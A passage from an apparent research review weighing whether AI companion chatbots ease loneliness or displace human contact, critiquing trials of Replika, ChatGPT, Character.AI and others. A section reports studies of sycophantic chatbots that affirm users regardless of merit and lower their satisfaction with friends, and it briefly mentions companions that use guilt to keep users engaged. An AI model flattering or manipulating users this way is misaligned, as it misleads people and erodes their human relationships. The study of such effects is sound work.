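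The usual reply is that many older people would otherwise have no company at all. This describes many of the people in these studies, including widowed Hyodol users living alone and Australian residents who spent much of the day sitting or asleep. If a robot gives them some pleasure when nobody was going to come, it displaces no one. The PARO trial also makes the charge of imitation seem less serious. Residents' moods were about as good with the seal switched off, when it is just a soft toy, and few people think it wrong to give a soft toy to someone with dementia.

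The reply is weaker as a guide to policy, because how many people have nobody depends partly on what governments and care providers pay for. Gulf Today's columnist fears that governments and providers will use robots to avoid harder measures, such as raising care workers' wages. A robot that doesn't reduce anyone's human contact this year could still make it easier to leave a care job unfilled next year, and a six-month study would not detect that.

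Sparrow and Sparrow proposed that older people themselves should deliberate about how care providers use robots. In interviews described in the 2026 scoping review, 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka discussed a robot that could hold a conversation. They saw value in its company but worried that it would replace people.

A funder could take both views seriously by paying for robots only where staff hours and visits do not fall. Existing staffing rules may not prevent cuts. Japanese law requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, but the ordinary nursing homes in the 2017 survey had one for every 1.2, so they could cut many staff and still comply.

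## The same minutes spent with a chatbot, a stranger or a diary

Researchers can test whether time with an AI companion would be better spent another way by randomly assigning people to spend the same minutes in different ways and then asking how lonely they feel. Two teams have done this, and their results seem to conflict. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. A team at the University of British Columbia found that texting a stranger made students less lonely, while a chatbot helped no more than a one-sentence diary.

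### Fifteen minutes

De Freitas and his co-authors first looked for signs that lonely people use companions. About a fifth of Replika's App Store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. On Cleverbot, an older chatbot, conversations that mentioned loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, and the rest lasted 18. Lonely users may therefore give companions more of their time than others do, but we can't tell from these figures whether that time helps them.

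To test that, the team ran an experiment in April 2023 with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant spent 15 minutes doing one of five things: chatting with "Jessie", a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3; chatting with Jessie after being told it was a person; chatting with another participant; watching YouTube; or sitting alone without any device. Before and after, everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire with items such as "I feel left out".

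| How people spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before (out of 100) | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by a small amount, about 0.25 SD, both after talking to the chatbot and after talking to another participant. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion was "on par only with interacting with another person" and better than watching YouTube.

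The groups were too small for either comparison to be secure. The chatbot's drop was 3.7 points larger than YouTube's, but the paper's test statistics imply a margin of error of almost 5 points either way. By the same calculation, a human partner could have been anywhere from about 7 points better than the chatbot to 6 points worse. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of one confusing comprehension question, but including those people gave similar results. The clearest finding is that talking to the chatbot was better than sitting alone with nothing to do.

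### Feeling heard

A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, gives the best evidence of why the chatbot helped. Its three chatbots all ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. One was a caring companion, another a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, and the third could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with the companion and by 2.1 with the assistant, but did not clearly change with the third chatbot.

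Participants also rated how much they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to take in what they said with attention, empathy and respect. The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling heard accounted for more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did. People rated both their loneliness and the chatbot after the same conversation, so someone who had cheered up for another reason may have rated the chatbot generously. But the researchers assigned the chatbot's instructions at random, and the caring instructions produced about four times as much relief as the formal ones.

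In a further experiment, the team asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had influenced people's answers. The companion group still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than people who had used the limited chatbot. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that neither distraction nor talking about oneself explains the effect. According to a seminar summary, Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), the chatbot also reduced loneliness more than journaling did.

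### A week of daily chats

The relief did not build up over a week. The analysis covered 314 people who chatted for 15 minutes every day with a GPT-4 companion that could remember earlier conversations, and 362 who only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a session (0.20 SD). Seven lasting drops of that size would have more than wiped out the average starting score of about 37, but most of each drop had gone by the next day. Loneliness declined gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster among those with a companion.

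In his 2026 review of the research, De Freitas calls this relief from loneliness "acute rather than durable". It still has value, because someone who feels better for part of every evening has a better week, even if they are just as lonely the following Monday. But temporary relief is a much weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

### Two weeks with a peer, a chatbot or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li first reported the UBC experiment in a 2025 thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, and published it in 2026 with Dunigan Folk, Abhay Singh, Lyle Ungar and Elizabeth Dunn. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence about their day. The team designed Sam to be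 an ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in.

The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the experiment and again on day 15. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the peer group's fall was statistically significant.

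Students sent eight to ten messages a day to a peer or to a chatbot called Sam, whereas a diary entry took one sentence. Messaging Sam therefore took more time than keeping the diary, but it did not make students any less lonely two weeks later. Texting a peer also helped two people, because the peer was another student in the experiment.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that an analysis of the messages found that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li suggests that giving support, as well as receiving it, makes people feel that they matter.

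Li's explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, since a fellow student differs from a chatbot in many other ways. One test would be to give some students a chatbot programmed to describe troubles of its own. If they became less lonely than students with Sam, that would support Li's explanation. But this change would also make the chatbot more like the companions that use guilt to keep people from leaving.

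When the experiment ended, a third of the peer group exchanged contact details to stay in touch. The chat rooms stayed open for another week, and Metko reports in the newsletter BrainPost that students in the peer group were more than twice as likely to keep using them as students in the chatbot group.

### Why the results differ

The results probably differ mainly because the researchers asked about loneliness at different times. De Freitas's team asked immediately after a chat, whereas Li's team compared loneliness before the experiment with loneliness two weeks later. The UBC students also answered short daily surveys, and their negative mood was lower after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. The same chatbot therefore gave some immediate relief but did not reduce loneliness over two weeks. Feeling heard may explain the relief, but it doesn't explain the lasting change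 well, because Sam was the more empathetic partner and produced no such change.

The human partners also differed. In De Freitas's experiment, the partner was an anonymous online worker whom the participant was unlikely to meet again. Li's students texted someone at their own university, who could later invite them to a study group or have lunch with them. A chatbot can match the pleasure of a conversation but can't offer that later contact, so comparing the two by how people feel after 15 minutes leaves out much of what makes a potential friend valuable.

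The participants also differed. De Freitas's were online adults averaging around 40 years old, while Li's were new students surrounded by others looking for friends. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, which left less room for Sam to help. The same was true of the peer group, but its loneliness still fell. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that lonelier people got more relief in De Freitas's experiments, so a lonelier group might have benefited more from Sam.

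De Freitas objects to the UBC comparison because the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and because it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, since the companion in his own week-long study had it and the relief still did not accumulate. The meeting is a more serious problem, because even a brief introduction may have made the students trust each other more. Researchers could test this by pairing some students with peers at a distant university whom they had never met. If their loneliness fell by as much, neither the introduction nor the prospect of meeting on campus would be essential.

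Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model by current standards, and a better one might do more. But the much older GPT-3 was already good enough to relieve loneliness for 15 minutes, so poor conversational skill is probably not why Sam had no lasting effect.

### Two trials that found lasting change

Two other trials suggest that a chatbot can have longer-lasting effects. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes an experiment by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo with 120 severely lonely Chinese students. Those randomly assigned to use Replika followed a detailed plan of conversations and exercises, while the others had counselling services and other campus support. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. The students probably knew which treatment the researchers hoped would work, which could have affected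 their answers. Still, this experiment followed students for far longer than the UBC experiment did, and its students started out much lonelier.

The other trial, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gave some of its 486 American students a wellbeing app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among those with the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, holds shares in the company.

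The Flourish app encourages students to pay compliments, have meaningful conversations and take other steps to connect with people. Cachia and colleagues suspect that these activities contributed to the fall in loneliness. If so, the benefit came partly from contact with other people and not only from the chatbot's company. Students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, so it could have taken very little time from other activities.

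Neither trial included a human partner for comparison. They are evidence that some chatbots can do lasting good, but they don't show whether the same minutes with a person would have done more.

### When people choose for themselves

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation. Participants rated the AI clearly above the stranger only if they had chosen the AI. Those who had wanted a person but got the AI rated it about as highly as others rated the stranger. For someone who can't find a person to talk to, a five-minute conversation with a chatbot therefore seems no worse than one with a stranger.

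Between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI over a stranger. In a separate four-week study of 981 people using ChatGPT, participants were asked whom they would choose to discuss personal issues with, and the question did not specify a stranger. Initially, 82% chose a person and only 25% chose AI, though they could choose both. Many people may like talking to an AI mainly because they don't want to confide in someone they have never met. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the real alternative is often a friend, partner or relative, so comparisons with strangers may understate what people give up by using a chatbot.

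The conversation also changed whom people wanted to talk to next. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose it for a future emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In the four-week study, the share willing to take personal issues to a person fell from 83% to 72% among those told to discuss personal topics, but hardly changed among those told to discuss impersonal ones. People may not act on these stated preferences. If they do, a chat that didn't replace time with anyone could still lead to later chats that replace calls to friends.

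### When nobody has arranged a partner

The UBC researchers found each student a partner, introduced the two and told both to write every day. The students therefore skipped the hardest part of making a friend, finding someone willing and risking rejection. The result shows that a willing peer is better than a chatbot, but many lonely people don't have one.

Time with an AI companion displaces little human contact when the alternative is a screen. A companion may give slightly more relief than YouTube, though that difference is uncertain. The advantage over doing nothing was much larger, at almost 12 points, but few people spend an evening without a phone, a pet or any other company. Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, accepts that companions could be valuable for people with fewer chances to socialise, such as isolated older adults.

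People are also more likely to have a willing partner if someone arranges one. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers reduced loneliness by making empathetic phone calls of about ten minutes, two to five times a week. A university could similarly pair new students who want someone to text. A student alone at midnight might watch YouTube if they didn't use a chatbot, but a university deciding whether to buy a chatbot for all its students could set up a pairing scheme instead.

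## Trials that gave people a chatbot for three or four weeks

Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot may still see less of other people. In three trials lasting three or four weeks, researchers asked participants about their relationships as well as their feelings. None showed that the chatbot reduced time with people, but none compared the social time of people with and without a chatbot. The most recent trial found that people who talked to a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their human contact, although they reported having about as much of it.

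### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 adults through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies. They randomly assigned each person to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task 6.6 days a week on average. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished.

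The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", which the researchers measured with an 18-item questionnaire that asked, for example, whether people were happy with their friendships and had support in a crisis. The groups also gave similar answers about whether their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships with family and friends.

The questionnaire did not measure how many hours people spent with others, so a participant could have seen friends less often and still scored well. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference below about 0.45 SD, which is five times the improvement in wellbeing that people got from leaving Facebook in 2018.

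The comparison with word games also hides most of any displacement, because Wordle takes up time too. If people fitted either task into the same idle ten minutes, the same share of that time came out of human contact in both groups, so the comparison cancels it out and leaves only the difference in spillover. The trial is therefore modest evidence that ten minutes a day with Replika has no large spillover, good or bad, but it gives little idea of how people would otherwise have spent those ten minutes.

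The groups did differ in how much they wanted company. After a week, the Replika users scored 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the third. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the Replika users' higher scores as a greater desire to connect with other people, which could be the start of a positive spillover. But the questions were only about whether participants wanted support, company or someone to talk to "right now", so some may have wanted more time with Replika.

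Most participants did not become attached to the chatbot. In a survey four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the Replika users said they had continued using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Only six of the 65 Replika users who answered were still chatting at that point. The opportunity cost could be large for people like these six, but there are too few of them to analyse.

### People who saw Replika as more human

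Participants who credited Replika with more human qualities, such as feelings and consciousness, tended to think it had a larger effect on their relationships. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. These reported effects were mostly good, since people who saw Replika as more human also tended to call it more helpful. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that such people treat the chatbot as they would a person, and that the habits they practise with it carry over to friends and family.

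Random assignment does not support this explanation, because it determined only who got Replika, not how human Replika seemed to them. A warm, optimistic person might think Replika had feelings and also say that it had helped, without either belief causing the other.

The word-game group gives some reason to suspect this. Players who attributed more human qualities to the games also reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33), although word games are unlikely to teach anyone to be a better friend. Some people probably give more emphatic answers whatever the question. Those who saw Replika as more human also did not score differently on the social health questionnaire, which asked about their friendships without asking them to judge Replika's influence.

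A better test would vary how human the chatbot seems. Half the participants could talk to a chatbot that describes its feelings, and the other half to the same chatbot with regular reminders that it is a program. If the first group's friendships changed more, that would support the explanation.

### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a larger trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the person liked). Shi and colleagues' findings on whom people would confide in, described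 in the previous section, appear to come from the same participants.

People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less with other people, and depended more on the chatbot. This was the result that attracted attention, with Fortune (2025) reporting that frequent, sustained use "may be linked to higher levels of loneliness".

Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, however, so this part of the study was not an experiment. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, but events during the month, such as a break-up, could have affected both ChatGPT use and contact with people. The MIT Media Lab acknowledged that the design could not establish whether longer use caused the worse outcomes. Cathy Fang, the lead author, was also wary of readers concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media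 Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

Any loss of time with friends must also have been small, because people used the chatbot so little. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The links between use and the outcomes were also weak, as Guingrich and Graziano point out in their review of earlier trials. A study of such light use cannot show the effects of spending two hours with a companion every evening.

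On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. There was no comparison group without ChatGPT, so either change could have happened anyway. Guingrich and Graziano describe a smaller study by Chandra and colleagues that comes closer to having such a group. In it, 89 people talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. After five weeks, the chatbot group were more attached to their chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they reported liking time with other people more than before. That is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean they spent more time with others.

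### What changed in the revised paper

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, but later revised their findings on how the groups differed. In March 2025, the MIT Media Lab reported several differences, including that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less emotional dependence at moderate levels of use. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. It still reports a link between heavier use and worse outcomes.

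There was already good reason to doubt the earlier differences, because the main models in the March version adjusted for daily minutes, which the type of chatbot can affect. Suppose an engaging voice keeps even moderately interested people talking for ten minutes a day, whereas only the loneliest people type for that long. Among ten-minute users, those with the voice would then be less lonely on average than those with text, so the voice would seem to relieve loneliness even if it had no effect. Adjusting for minutes can therefore undo the balance that random assignment creates between the full groups.

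The revised result suggests that the voice and the topic matter little when people chat for about five minutes a day. Because all nine groups chatted, it can't show whether chatting itself changes people's social lives. To find that out, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of chat time, such as five minutes a day for some and an hour for others.

Shi and colleagues found that personal conversations with ChatGPT made people less willing to confide in others. This suggests that a chatbot may change whom people want to talk to before it measurably changes how much they socialise.

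### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's views and reasoning regardless of their merit, is common in ordinary systems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how this affirmation affects users' relationships. They ran five studies with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026, using different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Language models tend to side with the user even when not told to, so the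 researchers ran each neutral reply through the model again to remove any affirming language.

The researchers first asked 228 people what they wanted when they needed advice. People wanted understanding and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but they wanted practical information about equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a problem of their own with one of the two chatbots. Those who got the sycophantic version felt more understood and appreciated, but no better informed. That chatbot therefore provided the kind of support people mainly look for from friends and family.

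In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed a problem with a chatbot, and then imagined discussing it with that person. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to have to work harder to make the person understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

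In the fourth and longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups reported spending about the same amount of time with others.

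The researchers express these differences as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the same unit as the SD figures in earlier sections. It can be read as the percentile at which the average person in the sycophantic group would rank among people in the neutral group, with the 50th percentile meaning no difference. The ranks below assume that answers follow a bell curve.

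| Outcome, sycophantic against neutral chatbot | Length of study | *d* | Rank of the average sycophantic-chatbot user in the neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort expected to make a confidant understand | One conversation | 0.18 | 57th percentile |
| Feeling of having talked enough | One conversation | 0.26 | 60th percentile |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | Three weeks | 0.19 | 58th percentile |
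| Satisfaction with human contact | Three weeks | −0.20 | 42nd percentile |
| Time spent with others | Three weeks | −0.03 | 49th percentile |

Feeling understood by the sycophantic chatbot did not bring the wider benefits that people usually get from being understood by others. Its users felt no more understood by the people in their lives than the neutral group did, and were no more willing to admit they might be wrong. This fits with the UBC experiment, in which students who used an empathetic chatbot for two weeks ended up no less lonely than those who kept a diary, and with a UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, which found no benefit to psychosocial health.

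People still liked the sycophantic version best. In the last study, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep using, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

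### The same hours, worth less

So far, displacement has meant a loss of hours spent with other people. The results of the three-week study suggest another kind of loss, in which a companion doesn't change how many hours people spend with others but reduces what they get from that time. A time diary would not show this loss.

The accounting rule from the first section would miss this too, because it counts only minutes. In the invented example there, a minute with a friend was worth 3 points to the user and a minute with a companion 2. Suppose someone spends an hour a day with friends, and using a companion lowers the value of each of those minutes from 3 points to 2.9. The user still spends an hour with friends but loses 6 points a day, as much as they would lose by giving six of those minutes to the companion instead. A fall from 3 to 2.9 is roughly proportional to the difference that Ibrahim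 and colleagues found, although answers on a seven-point scale do not translate neatly into value.

Displacement takes away only the minutes people spend with a companion, but lower satisfaction affects all the time they still spend with others. Lower satisfaction could therefore do the most harm to sociable people, who would seem to be least at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the main effects were concentrated among people with weak social networks.

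The effect on the user's friends is harder to determine. If the user enjoys an evening with them a little less, the friends may lose nothing. But someone who has already talked through a problem with a chatbot may not mention it at dinner, and the friends then lose the chance to help or offer a different opinion. They may also be relieved not to hear about the same problem again. The researchers asked participants what they expected from a conversation with a confidant, but did not observe any such conversations or question the confidants.

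Lower satisfaction could also reduce the time people spend with friends later. People tend to make fewer plans for things they enjoy less, so someone who finds friends a little disappointing in March may see less of them by September. A three-week study would probably end before any such negative spillover appeared.

### How strong the evidence is

The two groups differed in satisfaction by only 0.19 of a point on a seven-point scale, and both were fairly satisfied. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is right if the effect is real and lasts, but the evidence for both is weak.

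The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. Of the four main outcomes, only the inclination to ask the AI for advice clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. A study that measures many things can produce a modest difference by chance, even with statistical corrections, so the satisfaction result needs repeating.

The finding on time is also uncertain. With about 340 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.15 SD in either direction. The study could therefore have missed a drop in time with others almost as large as the drop in satisfaction from the sycophantic chatbot. Participants also estimated their own social time, which people do poorly.

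A more basic problem is the choice of comparison. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would otherwise have done. He applies this to Cheng and colleagues' research, which found that AI affirmed users more often than humans did. Those humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, and a user's husband or best friend might take the user's side more readily than they would. In one of the experiments, the researchers instructed the supposedly non-sycophantic AI to treat the user's actions as unacceptable, which few friends would do.

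Ibrahim and colleagues avoided that problem by making their comparison chatbot neutral instead of hostile. But few people with a personal problem would otherwise turn to an AI that used no affirming language. They might call a sister, worry alone, or ask an ordinary chatbot, which would probably be somewhat sycophantic.

The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 could have arisen because the sycophantic chatbot made friends seem less understanding or because the neutral one made them seem more so. People felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, but this gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In the researchers' statistical model, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Both explanations fit that result, since a friend may well seem warmer after several conversations with a chatbot that never takes sides. The researchers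 did not assign the size of the gap at random, so the model cannot prove that it affected satisfaction.

The group without a chatbot could have helped to decide between the explanations, but its members answered surveys only at the beginning and end. The questions about satisfaction and social time were in the surveys that chatbot users completed during the three weeks. Asking everyone the same weekly questions would be an easy improvement, and would also show whether using any chatbot reduced time with people, which the comparison between two chatbots cannot show.

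Another possible explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot turned people against whoever they had complained about. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with it did not make participants blame the other person more. Twelve conversations might do so, particularly as its advice was more self-centred than the other chatbots'.

The choice of topics probably made the effect larger than it would be in everyday use. The researchers picked situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. A person who mostly talks to a companion about football gives it fewer chances to take sides.

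The effect may also have been smaller because the chatbots kept no memory of past conversations, whereas many AI companions store what users tell them and can seem to know them well. Even without memory, the sycophantic chatbot's users felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. If that continued, the chatbot could eventually seem more understanding than users' friends, and users might become even less satisfied with those friends. But people might instead tire of constant agreement, or discount it as they do praise from someone who praises everyone.

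## Users of Character.AI, Replika and other chatbots followed for a year

Friendships usually take longer than three or four weeks to lapse, so three teams have followed chatbot users for a year or longer. None of the teams controlled how much people chatted. As in the four-week ChatGPT trial, the heavier users may already have been lonelier than others, or becoming so.

### Character.AI users a year later

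Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured three aspects of engagement with chatbots. Intensity combined daily chat time with attitudes, such as whether the person would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. Companionship use was how far people treated chatbots as company, and self-disclosure was how willing they were to tell chatbots personal things. Wellbeing was the average of six answers about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support. In the second survey, they also asked people how much time per day they had spent with others in person over the past week.

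People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The figures below are in standard deviations (SD). Someone one SD above average in intensity spent 0.17 SD less time with people than otherwise similar participants, which would put them at about the 43rd percentile.

| Engagement at the second survey | Link with time in person | Link between time in person and wellbeing | Indirect link with wellbeing, through time in person | Remaining direct link with wellbeing |
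|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Multiplying the first two links gives the indirect link, which is how much lower wellbeing would be if chatbots reduced the time users spent with people and this made users less happy. It is tiny, about 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The paper's abstract says that lower in-person contact "mainly" explained the link between chatbots and wellbeing, but the indirect link is only about 30% of the total. The direct link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for in-person time, but it was still more than twice as large as the indirect link.

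The order of events is also an assumption, because the table's figures for chatbot use, time spent with people in person and wellbeing all come from the same questionnaire. The figures would look much the same if unhappy people went out less and spent their evenings on Character.AI instead. The question about time in person included colleagues and classmates, so losing a job could have reduced someone's human contact, lowered their mood and left them more time for chatbots.

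The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so the study cannot show whether heavy users saw less of other people than they had a year earlier or had never seen much of them. It found less contact among heavier users but did not observe displacement, and it does not yield a diversion ratio. Even if both surveys had asked, a drop from eight hours a day with people to four would not have registered, because the highest of the six answer bands was "more than 3 hours" a day.

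The team measured chatbot use and wellbeing in both surveys, which allows a somewhat better test. If chatbots lower wellbeing over time, people who used them more at the start should be worse off a year later than others who began equally happy. Earlier use had almost no link of its own with later wellbeing (−0.03 or −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero). But that comparison held later use constant, so it left out any harm from continued use. Adding this back gives roughly −0.06 for intensity, which is still small. When Zhang and colleagues blended the two measurements of use, the link with wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier one. That pattern could come from a slow-acting harm, if people's habits changed during the year, or from unhappiness that led people to chat more.

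### Who came back, and who kept chatting

Nearly two thirds of the participants (62.9%) did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and the researchers could no longer contact them. This is less worrying than if hundreds had refused, but those who returned had started out less happy and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity, so the study provides the least evidence about the people whose opportunity cost may be highest.

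Dropout makes the averages easy to misread. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who returned for the second. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout by estimating how likely each person was to return, but this can't fully make up for differences the survey never measured, such as whether someone had started a new relationship and no longer had time for Prolific or Character.AI.

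The study is more convincing about how people's use of chatbots changed. Those who used them heavily at first were more likely to use them for company a year later. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described them in companionable terms rose from 173 to 217. Chatbot use that starts as entertainment can apparently turn into company. The diversion ratio for human contact might then rise, as chats began to replace phone calls instead of television programmes.

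About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots. They would be worth studying separately, because if their social lives recovered after they quit, that would be some evidence that chatbots had been displacing their social contact. The researchers included them in the main analysis with zero engagement, and leaving them out gave similar results.

### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

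If loneliness leads people to use chatbots, researchers could mistake it for an effect of that use, an error known as reverse causation. Zhang and colleagues' published models do not test whether low wellbeing in the first survey predicted more chatbot use in the second. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested whether chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted chatbot use. They followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Folk and Dunn had both worked on the experiment in which students texted a peer, a chatbot or a diary.

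Researchers typically separate the two directions with a pair of equations:

later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *g* × earlier loneliness

The first equation compares people who were equally lonely to begin with, and *b* shows whether those who chatted more became lonelier. The second compares people who chatted equally, and *g* shows whether the lonelier ones went on to chat more. If loneliness increases chatbot use but not the reverse, *g* should be positive and *b* close to zero. If each increases the other, both should be positive. Some versions compare each person with their own average instead of with other people, so that lifelong shyness, for example, cannot produce a false result.

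The equations cannot rule out that an event such as a break-up affected both chatbot use and loneliness. If someone turns to a chatbot the week of a break-up and gets lonelier over the following months, this raises *b* even if the chatbot did no harm. Surveys several months apart will also probably miss a bad week that sends someone to a chatbot for a few days.

Folk and Dunn found that greater social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in connection. They conclude that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier.

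That conclusion would be stronger if both directions had appeared on the same measure. A single question measures loneliness only roughly, because a person's answer may depend on how their day is going. The broader measure is steadier and so more reliable, but it also leaves less change for chatbot use to predict. The lack of an effect on connection therefore doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Both results could also be right. Someone might have the same friends and feel as supported as before, yet feel more alone because those friends now seem less understanding than the chatbot. That would resemble the lower satisfaction with human contact in the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots.

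Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, which makes a chance result more likely. A new study could test the same two paths with measures chosen beforehand. It should also measure how much time people spend with others, since loneliness and feeling disconnected are imperfect signs of displacement.

### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Reddit posts are a different kind of record because people write them at the time, without a researcher asking. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected everything these users had posted on the site in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum.

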